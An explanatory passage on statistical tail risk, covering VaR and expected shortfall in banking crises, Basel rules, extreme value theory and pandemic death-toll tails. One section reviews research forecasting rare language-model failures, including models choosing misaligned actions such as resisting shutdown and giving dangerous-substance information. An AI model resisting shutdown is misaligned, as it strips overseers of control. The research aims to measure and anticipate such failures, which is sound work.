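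As with LTCM, neither a heavier tail nor a larger standard deviation is enough alone to account for the losses. Under the Student t, one such day is still expected only once in about three centuries. If the returns were Gaussian but the standard deviation was five times what Goldman assumed, the losses were five-sigma events, which Dowd and colleagues expect once in about 14,000 years. With both changes, one such day is expected about every two and a half years.

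A fivefold rise in the standard deviation also needs an explanation. Many funds that traded on statistical patterns had borrowed money to buy similar shares. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest, which then had to sell too. A Student t distribution fitted to calmer years would have given a large daily loss a much higher probability, but it would not have predicted this run of forced sales.

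### The Gaussian copula

In the larger crisis of 2007–9, many of the worst losses came from securities backed by pools of mortgages. In 2000, the quantitative analyst David Li had proposed modeling defaults with the Gaussian copula, a formula that joins the separate probabilities of several events into a joint distribution. It became a standard method for pricing securities backed by many loans.

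In the simplest form of the model, a loan defaults if √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·Z falls below a threshold. M is a Gaussian shock to the whole economy, Z is a separate Gaussian shock to that loan, and ρ is the correlation between loans. The analyst sets the threshold to give each loan the right probability of default. In a very large pool the individual shocks cancel out, so the share of loans that default depends only on M.

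Suppose a "senior" security loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans in such a pool default. The table gives the probability of such a loss under several assumptions.

| Default probability per loan | Correlation | Copula | Chance that over 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | Gaussian | 1 in 28,000 |
| 2% | 0.3 | Gaussian | 1 in 150 |
| 6% | 0.1 | Gaussian | 1 in 120 |
| 6% | 0.3 | Gaussian | 1 in 17 |
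| 2% | 0.1 | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 45 |

Even if the Gaussian copula is correct, wrong inputs can make a risky security look almost riskless. Tripling the default probability raises the risk more than 200-fold, and tripling both that and the correlation raises it about 1,700-fold. Changing the shape of the distribution by switching to a Student t copula raises the risk about 600-fold, even with the same inputs. That copula multiplies every loan's shock by the same random factor, so the errors share one unknown width and don't cancel across the pool.

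The inputs were wrong in the crisis. Analysts had estimated them mostly with data from years when house prices were rising, and many more subprime borrowers defaulted than the analysts expected. A heavier-tailed copula would have made senior securities look riskier but would not have corrected the assumed default rates.

Incentives and leverage also played a large part. The banks that assembled the securities paid the agencies that rated them, and high ratings let investors hold the securities with little capital. Many investors had financed their holdings with short-term loans. When lenders withdrew, these investors had to sell into a market with few buyers, and prices fell further than the defaults alone would have justified.

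### What Taleb blamed for the crisis

In September 2009, Taleb testified against VaR before a subcommittee of the US House Committee on Science and Technology, at a hearing on the role of financial models in the meltdown. *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* (Taleb, 2010) attributes the crisis to VaR and similar methods, but also to growing debt, complex derivatives, globalization, economists who underestimated the danger, and bonuses that rewarded managers for hiding rare risks.

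Taleb's argument about bonuses holds even if everyone assumes the correct tail. Suppose a trade has a 98 percent chance of earning $1 million in a year and a 2 percent chance of losing $60 million. It loses $220,000 a year on average, yet it has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a loss. A manager who receives a tenth of each year's profit and repays nothing after a loss gains from the trade at the shareholders' expense. If the loss is equally likely on any trading day, its daily probability is about 0.008 percent, so even a correctly calculated 99.9 percent daily VaR excludes it.

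Taleb also claims that VaR increases risk-taking, because people rely on a number even when they know it is irrelevant. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave 50 percent longer sentences after a high roll. The experiment supports the general idea that arbitrary numbers influence experts, but it doesn't measure VaR's effect on banks. Traders may take more risk under a low VaR simply because their limits allow it.

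The 2010 essay therefore supports a limited criticism of VaR better than it supports the claim that VaR was the main cause of the crisis. VaR gave managers and regulators a reassuring figure that excluded the largest losses, when leverage and bonuses made those losses more likely. A bank that used a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, could still have had this problem.

### Basel's multiplier and the exceptions test

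VaR does not require a Gaussian distribution, and its users had reason to know that returns were not Gaussian, since Mandelbrot and Fama had published evidence of this in the 1960s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, also left a margin for error. Its 1996 rules let banks with approved models base their trading capital on a ten-day 99 percent VaR, but required them to multiply the recent average of that VaR by at least 3.

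Gerhard Stahl, a German bank supervisor, offered a justification for this number in 1997 using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a deviation of k standard deviations or more to 1/k². If the distribution is symmetric, the chance of a loss that large is at most 1/(2k²). Setting this bound to 1 percent gives k = 7.07, which is 3.04 times the Gaussian figure of 2.33. A multiplier of about 3 therefore covers the worst case for a bank that wrongly assumes Gaussian returns.

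The Committee chose the multiplier of 3 before this justification appeared, and the justification requires a symmetric distribution and a correct standard deviation. Without symmetry, the multiplier would have to be about 4.3. The justification still weakens the claim that regulators relied on the bell curve. Banks could multiply a one-day VaR by √10 to get a ten-day VaR, so the capital requirement came to 3 × √10 × 2.33, or about 22 daily standard deviations. If daily returns followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a single day's loss would exceed that about once in 200 years.

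The Committee also tested the models by counting exceptions, days when the loss exceeded the one-day 99 percent VaR. A correct model should average about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions left the multiplier at 3, five to nine raised it in steps, and ten or more raised it to 4.

This test is poor at detecting a wrong tail. If a bank uses a Gaussian VaR with the right standard deviation but returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it should expect 3.4 exceptions a year instead of 2.5. It would have four or fewer in about 74 percent of years, compared with 89 percent for a correct model. The test is much better at detecting a wrong standard deviation. If returns are Gaussian and their volatility doubles while the bank's VaR stays the same, the bank should expect about 31 exceptions a year.

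In 2002, Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien published the first detailed study of the VaR figures that large banks used. They examined six US banks from January 1998 to March 2000, a period in which each bank should have had five or six exceptions. Most had fewer, because their VaR figures were generally too high. But some losses far exceeded VaR, and the exceptions clustered, especially in the turmoil of 1998. Berkowitz and O'Brien concluded that the banks had difficulty predicting changes in volatility. A simple GARCH model, fitted only to a bank's past trading results, did about as well as the bank's own much more detailed model.

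O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń extended this work to the later crisis in a 2017 study. Bank VaR was again very conservative before the crisis, but during it the banks had far too many exceptions, which came in clusters. GARCH-based figures had fewer exceptions in the crisis and no clustering.

Risk models that responded slowly to rising volatility explain these results better than a light tail alone. If the distribution were fixed and only its tail were too light, the banks would have had slightly too many exceptions every year, scattered at random. Instead, they had too few for years and then too many at once. The results also count against Taleb's dismissal of GARCH as a complete failure in practice. But exceptions at the 99 percent level provide little information about the much larger losses that concern Taleb most, and trading results exclude many of the loans and other assets on which banks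 lost money.

### Statisticians on *The Black Swan*

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb extended his argument beyond banks and accused statisticians of relying on the bell curve where it does not apply. *The American Statistician* published several reviews of the book that August, along with a response from Taleb. Robert Lund wrote that professional statisticians would find the book "ubiquitously naive". Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe praised parts of it but considered much of its criticism of statisticians unfounded. Aaron Brown, who worked in financial risk management, complained that Taleb seemed unaware of nonparametric and robust methods, which don't assume a bell curve. Yet Brown called the book "essential reading" and urged statisticians to look past the insults.

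Taleb responded that standard methods are reliable in Mediocristan, where extremes matter little, or when a decision depends only on whether an event happens. They become unreliable in Extremistan, where extremes matter a lot, if the consequences also grow with the size of the event. He argued that better techniques do not remove this limit, because an analyst needs data to identify the distribution but must know the distribution to judge whether there are enough data.

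The reviewers were right that statistics as a field does not depend on the Gaussian and that statisticians had studied heavy tails for decades. But the existence of better methods is a weak defence of institutions that did not use them. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology*, a generally favourable assessment, had already described the dominance of Gaussian assumptions in risk management software as "an industry-wide model risk".

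### From VaR to expected shortfall

After the crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace 99 percent VaR with 97.5 percent ES as the basis for capital in banks' own models. The new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), also requires banks to calibrate ES to a period of severe stress and to assume that less liquid positions take longer to sell. These two requirements directly address rising volatility and illiquidity. Supervisors still count VaR exceptions to test the models.

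Switching from 99 percent value at risk (VaR) to 97.5 percent expected shortfall (ES) barely changes the risk estimate under a Gaussian model, from 2.33 to 2.34 standard deviations. If returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the correct estimate rises from 2.62 to 2.91 standard deviations. A bank that keeps a Gaussian model therefore gains almost no protection from ES, because its model omits the heavy tail. Its understatement of the risk measure grows from 11 to 20 percent.

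ES removes one way of hiding risk, because the bond with a 99 percent VaR of zero has an ES of $28. But Taleb calls ES "equally defective", on the grounds that past losses do not predict future ones. ES is also hard to estimate, because in 250 days of data a 97.5 percent ES is the average of only about six losses, and one extreme day can dominate it. It is still a better measure for setting capital than VaR, which ignores the size of the worst losses.

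By early December 2026, none of the three main Western jurisdictions had completed the change. In the United States, the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) describes a joint proposal that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 19 March 2026, covering market risk for banks with significant trading activity. The proposal would replace the VaR-based measure with an ES-based one that "better accounts for tail risk", according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026). Comments closed on 18 June, and the final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told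 Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finalize the rules shortly, but gave no date.

The European Union's new market-risk rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission has already postponed them twice, and the Council of the EU says the Commission cannot postpone them again. On 4 June 2026, the Commission instead adopted three years of relief, including a multiplier to offset the effect on banks whose capital requirements would rise. The relief will also start on 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). The Commission is still preparing longer-term reforms (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

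The United Kingdom will apply most of its new Basel rules from 1 January 2027, but HM Treasury gives 1 January 2028 as the date for market-risk capital under banks' internal models. During 2027, banks can keep using models that supervisors have already approved, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). In June 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, proposed further adjustments to the approach for internal models (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026).

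Many banks may not use ES models to set their capital even when the rules are in force. In *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, Wilkes (2026) reports that risk managers expect the latest revisions to increase the use of internal models only slightly, on a limited number of trading desks. The other desks will use a standardized method, in which regulators choose the size of the price changes that a bank must be able to withstand.

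## Modelling the tail explicitly

Expected shortfall protects a bank only if the bank's model has roughly the right tail, but a model fitted to all of the bank's returns takes its shape mainly from ordinary days. An analyst using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima and other rare values, instead fits a distribution to the largest losses alone and extrapolates from it.

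Maximum likelihood fits a distribution to the whole sample. If 950 of 1,000 returns lie in the middle, a curve that fits those 950 slightly better can have the higher likelihood even if it fits the other 50 badly. Returns in the middle and in the tail may also have different causes. Forced selling moves prices in a crisis but hardly matters on an ordinary day, so a formula that fits ordinary days may not fit a crisis.

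### Fitting the excesses over a threshold

The method relies on a theorem that August Balkema and Laurens de Haan published in 1974 and James Pickands in 1975. Let X be a loss and u a high threshold. When a loss exceeds u, the excess has the distribution

F_u(y) = P(X − u ≤ y | X > u).

By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, nearly every continuous distribution in common use has a scale β, which depends on u, such that

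the largest gap between F_u(y) and G(y), over all y, → 0 as u approaches the largest possible loss,

where G is the generalized Pareto distribution:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), or 1 − exp(−y/β) if ξ = 0.

Excesses over a high enough threshold follow approximately the same two-parameter formula, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For a Pareto loss, the formula is exact. The chance that a loss above u also exceeds u + y is (1 + y/u)^(−alpha), a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 1/alpha and β = u/alpha. A positive ξ means a power law, and a negative ξ means losses have an upper limit. The Gaussian, the Laplace and the lognormal all have a ξ of zero, so ξ does not separate light tails from heavy ones.

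In practice the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a threshold u. A common aid is to plot the average excess over each possible threshold, because under a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1 the plot is a straight line.
2. Subtract u from each of the N losses above it, and estimate ξ and β from these excesses by maximum likelihood.
3. Multiply the fitted tail by the share of all n observations that exceed u, which gives P(X > x) ≈ (N/n)(1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).
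4. Solve for the loss that has probability q of being exceeded: VaR = u + (β/ξ)[(nq/N)^(−ξ) − 1].
5. Calculate ES = (VaR + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ). If ξ is 1 or more, ES is infinite.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies the method to 2,777 returns on each of three French stocks, after filtering out changes in volatility. For one stock, 153 filtered values exceed a threshold of 1.5, and the fit gives a ξ of 0.08 and a β of 0.53. With these values, the formulas give a 99 percent VaR of 2.47 and ES of 3.13. The published 99 percent VaR is 2.90, which matches the formula at 99.5 percent. The level exceeded once in 10,000 days is 5.85.

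The 99 percent VaR is much more reliable than the once-in-10,000-days level. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, or 0.09, so a 95 percent interval runs from −0.09, which implies an upper limit on losses, to 0.25, which implies a power law with an alpha of 4. Moving ξ from the bottom of that interval to the top, and adjusting β to match, changes the 99 percent VaR by only about 0.02, because about 28 observations lie beyond it. The same change raises the once-in-10,000-days level from about 4.5 to 8.4.

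The threshold has to be high because the theorem concerns a limit, which some distributions approach slowly. Just above two standard deviations, the Gaussian tail resembles a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = −0.16. An analyst who extrapolated from that distribution would conclude that no value can exceed 4.7 standard deviations, although the Gaussian has no upper bound.

### The Hill estimator

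If the analyst already assumes a power law, only alpha remains to be estimated. Sort the observations from largest to smallest, call them X₁, X₂ and so on, and use the k largest. The Hill estimator is

1/alpha = the average of ln(X_i / X_(k+1)) for i from 1 to k.

This is the maximum likelihood estimate for a Pareto tail, because the logarithm of the ratio of a Pareto variable to its minimum has an exponential distribution with mean 1/alpha.

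*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics. The five largest, in millions, are the Black Death (137.5), the Plague of Justinian (62.5), the 1918 influenza (58.5), HIV/AIDS (30) and the third plague pandemic (18.5). The sixth largest, an epidemic in sixteenth-century Mexico, killed 10 million and serves as the threshold. Dividing each of the five by 10 and taking natural logarithms gives 2.62, 1.83, 1.77, 1.10 and 0.62. Their average is 1.59, and alpha is its reciprocal, 0.63.

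The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its last column gives the chance, extrapolated from each fit, that an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths kills more than a billion people.

| Epidemics used | Threshold (deaths) | Alpha | Standard error | Chance of over a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 million | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 10 million | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.38% |
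| 8 | 2.25 million | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.87% |
| 14 | 1 million | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.71% |
| 24 | 200,000 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.3% |
| 43 | 30,000 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 1.9% |

Lowering the threshold reduces the standard error, but it also brings in epidemics that may not belong to the tail, so the most precise estimate in the table may not be the most accurate. The choice of threshold alone changes the estimated probability of a billion deaths 16-fold, and none of the standard errors includes that uncertainty.

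### Fitting the whole distribution, or filtering first

An analyst who wants to avoid choosing a threshold can fit a Student t distribution to the whole sample, estimating its centre, scale and degrees of freedom by maximum likelihood. The fit uses every observation and produces a complete predictive distribution, but the estimated degrees of freedom then depend heavily on the middle of the sample.

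A Student t or generalized Pareto distribution fitted to raw returns doesn't account for today's volatility. McNeil and Frey (1999) account for it in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* by combining extreme value theory with a GARCH model. They write each return as μ + σz, where μ is the expected return, σ is the volatility from the GARCH model, and z is a random shock. They use the estimates of μ and σ to recover the shocks, then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest ones. Tomorrow's VaR is μ plus σ times the VaR of the shocks, and tomorrow's ES is μ plus σ times their ES.

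Ignoring μ, the French stock's figure of 2.47 gives a 99 percent VaR of about 2.5 percent when σ is 1 percent and 7.4 percent when σ is 3 percent. The tail's width changes with volatility, but its shape stays fixed. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) filters the shares in the S&P 100 index this way and compares three treatments of the shocks: their observed quantiles, a skewed Student t, and an extreme value model fitted to 50 tail observations.

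Filtering out changes in volatility is not enough if the model still assumes light-tailed noise. Cotter (2011), in *Varying the VaR for Unconditional and Conditional Environments*, studied stock index futures from twelve European exchanges and found that the bias from assuming normality remained after GARCH filtering.

Backtests compare these methods by counting violations, which the Basel rules call exceptions. *Multivariate heavy-tailed models for Value-at-Risk estimation* (2010) compares a Gaussian model with one resembling the Student t and one resembling Mandelbrot's stable distributions. It uses three versions of a test, each with about 4,290 forecasts. In *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves*, Chaouch and Bouchentouf (2026) tested GARCH models with Student t shocks and with an extreme value tail on a fund of US stocks over about 2,230 days.

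| Backtest | Expected | Gaussian | Student t | Stable | Extreme value tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, 95% VaR | 5% | 4.5–4.9% | 4.7–5.2% | 4.8–5.2% | not tested |
| 2010, 99% VaR | 1% | 1.4–1.5% | 1.4–1.5% | 1.1–1.5% | not tested |
| 2026, 99.5% VaR | 0.5% | no figure | 0.94% | no figure | 0.63% |

The Gaussian results in the 2010 test are close to what heavy-tailed shocks would produce. Li and Peng found an alpha of 4.7 for filtered S&P 500 returns, close to that of a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. If shocks follow that distribution, losses would exceed a Gaussian VaR 4.4 percent of the time at the 95 percent level and 1.5 percent of the time at the 99 percent level. Yet the Student t model had almost as many violations as the Gaussian at 99 percent. A heavier tail does not help much if the model gets the volatility or the links between assets wrong.

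In the 2026 test, a correct model should have had about 11 violations. The Student t model had 21, and a correct model would have that many or more in only about one such test in 200. The extreme value model had 14, an excess that could easily be due to chance. If shocks followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a Gaussian VaR at this level would have about 23 violations.

The extreme value tail therefore improved the average violation rate, but the violations were still poorly timed, with too many close together. Chaouch and Bouchentouf also proposed a model that predicts tomorrow's volatility from the full path of today's minute-by-minute prices. In periods of market stress, it was the only one of five models to pass tests of both the number of violations and their clustering. In calm markets it overestimated risk, and the GARCH model with an extreme value tail had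 the better average score for VaR and ES together.

### Historical pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb attempted a much harder extrapolation with their list of 72 epidemics, which runs from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. Each epidemic killed at least 1,000 people, with a median toll of 76,000 and an average of 4.9 million. They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics above a threshold of 200,000 deaths and estimated a ξ of 1.62, or an alpha of about 0.6, which implies an infinite mean.

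The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values for which the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data might show that the mean is finite, but say the variance would still be infinite.

As with war deaths, the true mean has to be finite, so they transformed the tolls before fitting the tail. If L is the smallest toll, H is the world population of 7.7 billion and Y is the recorded toll, the transformed toll is

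Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. The transformation hardly changes the death tolls in the record. The Black Death's toll, for example, rises from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. But the toll of an epidemic that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.85 billion to 5.3 billion, and a toll of 7 billion would rise to about 18.5 billion.

Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. Their fitted parameters imply a shadow mean of about 57 million. The 20.1 million figure appears to come from using the scale for all 72 epidemics instead of the scale for the 25 above the threshold. Nearly 90 percent of the 57 million comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, and no epidemic that deadly has been recorded.

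To test whether errors in the historical record matter, they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20 percent, repeating this 10,000 times, and separately removed up to seven epidemics at a time. In every case, ξ stayed above 1. Its standard deviation in the first test was only 0.10, a fifth of the standard error, because that test accounts for errors in recording the epidemics but not for chance in which epidemics happened.

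Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objected that most of the data came from a Wikipedia list with obvious gaps. The list has only one epidemic that began between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. A history of epidemics in Spain describes ten with more than 10,000 deaths that the list omits. Removing more events at random cannot correct for this, because the missing epidemics are not a random selection.

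A lognormal distribution also fits the data. Corral fitted one to all 72 epidemics and simulated data from it, and the simulated data passed the same graphical checks for a power law, including a maximum-to-sum ratio that had not reached zero after 72 events. A formal comparison favoured the lognormal over the full range, and the power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics. The simulated lognormal data typically included a stretch of about that length that also looked like a power law.

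The lognormal explains why alpha changes with the threshold. Its apparent alpha rises slowly as the threshold increases. Corral's formula gives 0.34 at 30,000 deaths, 0.52 at a million and 0.65 at 10 million, close to the Hill table's estimates of 0.33, 0.48 and 0.63. A true power law would show such a trend only by chance.

Corral adds that the Hill estimator always returns a positive ξ, so a positive value from it is not evidence of a power law. This is right, but it applies less to the main estimate of 1.62, which comes from a generalized Pareto fit that can in principle return zero or a negative value. The more serious problem is that a lognormal this wide looks like a power law at any threshold that leaves enough epidemics to analyse.

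Theory gives some support to Cirillo and Taleb. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. Outbreaks stay small if R is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. When R is exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an alpha of 0.5. Corral suggests that control measures may keep R near 1 in large epidemics, because people respond when deaths rise and relax when they fall. But he regards the model as highly idealized, and a theoretical reason to expect a power law does not strengthen the historical evidence for one.

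### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers can't wait for another 72 pandemics to check the extrapolation, but with language models they can generate as many new cases as they need. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small set of prompts could predict the worst response to a much larger set.

A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has a probability p of producing a given unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. This is an exponential tail, the generalized Pareto case with ξ = 0. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extended it.

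Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million (10^-6), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000 (10^-4). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and under the straight-line assumption each further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies it by two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have a p of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

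The comparison method fitted a lognormal to −ln p for the whole small set, so typical prompts determined the tail. Both methods used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The errors below are average absolute differences between the forecast and actual base-10 logarithms of p.

| Test | Extreme value tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown | 0.057 | 0.119 |
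| Giving specific information about dangerous substances | 1.672 | 2.371 |

In the first test, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.14 for the extreme value tail and 1.32 for the lognormal. Some of these cases were easy because a prompt in the small set had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In cases without such a prompt, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. In the second test, the forecasts were typically off by factors of 47 and 235, so even the better method gave only a rough idea of the risk.

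The direction of the errors may matter more to a developer. In the second test, the extreme value forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, and the lognormal forecast was too low 72 percent of the time. But the lognormal had the smaller average error in p itself, 0.056 compared with 0.073, when Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions at a time.

This is good evidence for fitting the tail separately when the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which the design guaranteed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed what happens otherwise and divided the forecast error into three main parts:

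- Noise from the few highest scores. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.
- Curvature. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the true scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low. If it is lighter, the forecast is too high.
- A missing component. If a rare kind of prompt has much higher scores than the rest and the small set contains none, the line describes only the common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

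Their paper gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test with a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of missing it, but ten billion prompts in actual use would include it about 100 times. No method of fitting the tail can recover information that the sample lacks. Similarly, data from calm years under a fixed exchange rate contain no warning of the day the government abandons it.

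Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. Here, p was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, and by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

One remedy is to retrain the model so that its highest scores fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret. It works only when the forecaster can change the system, so it can't be used for markets or epidemics.

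### Dependence, change and weak tests

Standard errors for tail fits usually assume that the extreme observations are independent. If large losses come in groups of four, with each group reflecting one event, the French stock's 153 exceedances carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The standard error of ξ then doubles, and the 95 percent interval for ξ widens to about −0.26 to 0.42. McNeil and Frey's filter removes much of this clustering, but how much depends on how well the GARCH model tracks volatility.

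Extrapolation also assumes that the process stays the same. Estimating a loss expected once in 10,000 trading days means assuming that markets behave the same way for about 40 years. Corral raises the same objection for epidemics, since medieval and modern diseases spread differently and modern control measures should work better. Even a small change can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

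Standard tests are poor at identifying the best of several VaR methods run side by side. Researchers usually give each VaR forecast a penalty every day and compare the averages. For a 99 percent VaR, the usual penalty is 1 percent of the gap between the loss and VaR if the loss stays below VaR, and 99 percent if the loss exceeds it. Over a long enough period, the correct forecast has the lowest average penalty.

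Suppose returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the correct VaR is 2.62 standard deviations, while a Gaussian model gives 2.33. On an ordinary day the Gaussian model scores better by 0.003, because its forecast is closer to the small loss. On a day with a loss beyond 2.62 it scores worse by 0.29, but only about five such days occur in two years. If the days are independent, the Gaussian model has the better average score in more than a third of two-year samples, even though it understates risk.

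In *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, Bauer (2025) used simulations with realistic changes in volatility to study two methods of comparing forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts, and the model confidence set eliminates the worst of several. For risk measures at the 1 and 2.5 percent levels, both methods had little power to detect models that understate risk. With up to two years of data, they sometimes found a statistically significant difference in favour of the worse model. Bauer concludes that reliable comparisons need several years of forecasts, during which the market may change.

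A bank can therefore go years without rejecting a bad tail model, even with a better test than Basel's count of exceptions. Scoring VaR and ES together gives more statistical power once there are at least two years of forecasts, but extreme days are still scarce.

### Taleb's position

Taleb accepts extreme value theory. He and Cirillo call it "the natural candidate to handle pandemics", and point to the Netherlands, where engineers used it to model the highest sea levels when deciding how high to build dykes. They argue that when tails are heavy, the extremes carry most of the information and ordinary observations are close to noise.

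But Taleb distrusts exact answers. Cirillo and Taleb describe their own results as "rough estimates". In a statement on pandemic forecasting, Taleb (2020) wrote that forecasting a single number for a fat-tailed variable violates both common sense and probability theory, and that risk management should focus on the properties of the tail. In his monograph, Taleb recalls a finance professor who complained that Taleb shows what is wrong without offering many substitutes. Taleb replied that a pilot is better off with no instrument than with a faulty one, and that telling the pilot the plane is defective saves lives.

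The evidence supports this caution about numerical estimates, including Cirillo and Taleb's own shadow mean, which depends almost entirely on extrapolation. But the warning about pandemics holds even without the power law. Under Corral's lognormal, an epidemic that has already killed a million people has an expected final toll of about 109 million.

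## From the probability of an event to the size of the loss

A forecaster may correctly predict that an epidemic will kill more than a million people and still have little idea how many will die. Taleb bases much of his later criticism of forecasting on the distinction between binary forecasts, which concern whether an event will happen, and continuous exposures, where the gain or loss grows with the size of the event. A bet on an election is binary, because it pays the same however large the winning margin. The deaths in a war and the losses in a market crash are continuous. Taleb calls continuous exposures "vanilla", the options traders' term for an ordinary option as opposed to one that pays a fixed sum.

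### How far losses overshoot a threshold

Let P(K) be the chance that a loss X exceeds a threshold K. Multiplying K by P(K) underestimates the expected loss from such events, because every one of them is larger than K. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the full expression:

expected loss from events beyond K = K · P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from K to infinity.

The integral accounts for the overshoot. In a power law, P(x) equals P(K) · (x/K)^(−alpha) for x above K, so the integral is K · P(K)/(alpha − 1) if alpha is above 1. Adding the two terms and dividing by P(K) gives the average size of a loss that exceeds K:

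E[X | X > K] = K · alpha/(alpha − 1).

For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent alpha, the average loss among losses above a threshold K is 1.5K when alpha is 3 and about 7.7K when alpha is 1.15. The average is infinite if alpha is 1 or less. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average is roughly K + σ²/K at high thresholds, so its ratio to K approaches 1 as K grows.

| Average loss beyond K, divided by K | K exceeded once in 1,000 | K exceeded once in a million | Limit |
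|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pareto, alpha = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.15 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) counts a distribution as thin-tailed if this ratio tends to 1. The lognormal meets that definition, although its tail is heavy in the usual sense. Its ratio falls very slowly, and at the one-in-1,000 threshold this lognormal overshoots by more than a power law with an alpha of 3 does.

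Suppose a forecaster correctly tells an insurer that a client has a 1 percent chance each year of losing more than $10 million. The insurer's expected annual cost of covering such losses in full is about $115,000 if the client's losses are Gaussian, $150,000 if they follow a power law with an alpha of 3, and $767,000 if alpha is 1.15. Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, an insurer that priced the contract on the Gaussian assumption could be charging less than a sixth of what it needs to cover its expected cost.

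Market data fall between these extremes. In Taleb's 43 series of returns, moves beyond 10 mean absolute deviations averaged about 1.4 times that threshold for gains and 1.5 times for losses, as they would under a power law with an alpha between 3.1 and 3.6. Taleb exaggerates the effect in his text, where he gives the average move beyond 10 as "around 18".

### Right about the event, wrong about the loss

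In Taleb's book *Fooled by Randomness*, a trader tells his manager that the market will probably rise, while holding a position that profits if it falls. The trader can be right to do so. If the market has a 70 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling 10 percent, its expected change is −2.3 percent.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected US real estate to fall before it did, and set up a position that would gain from a moderate decline but lose heavily from a severe one. The decline was severe, and according to Taleb the bank lost $10 billion on its "hedge".

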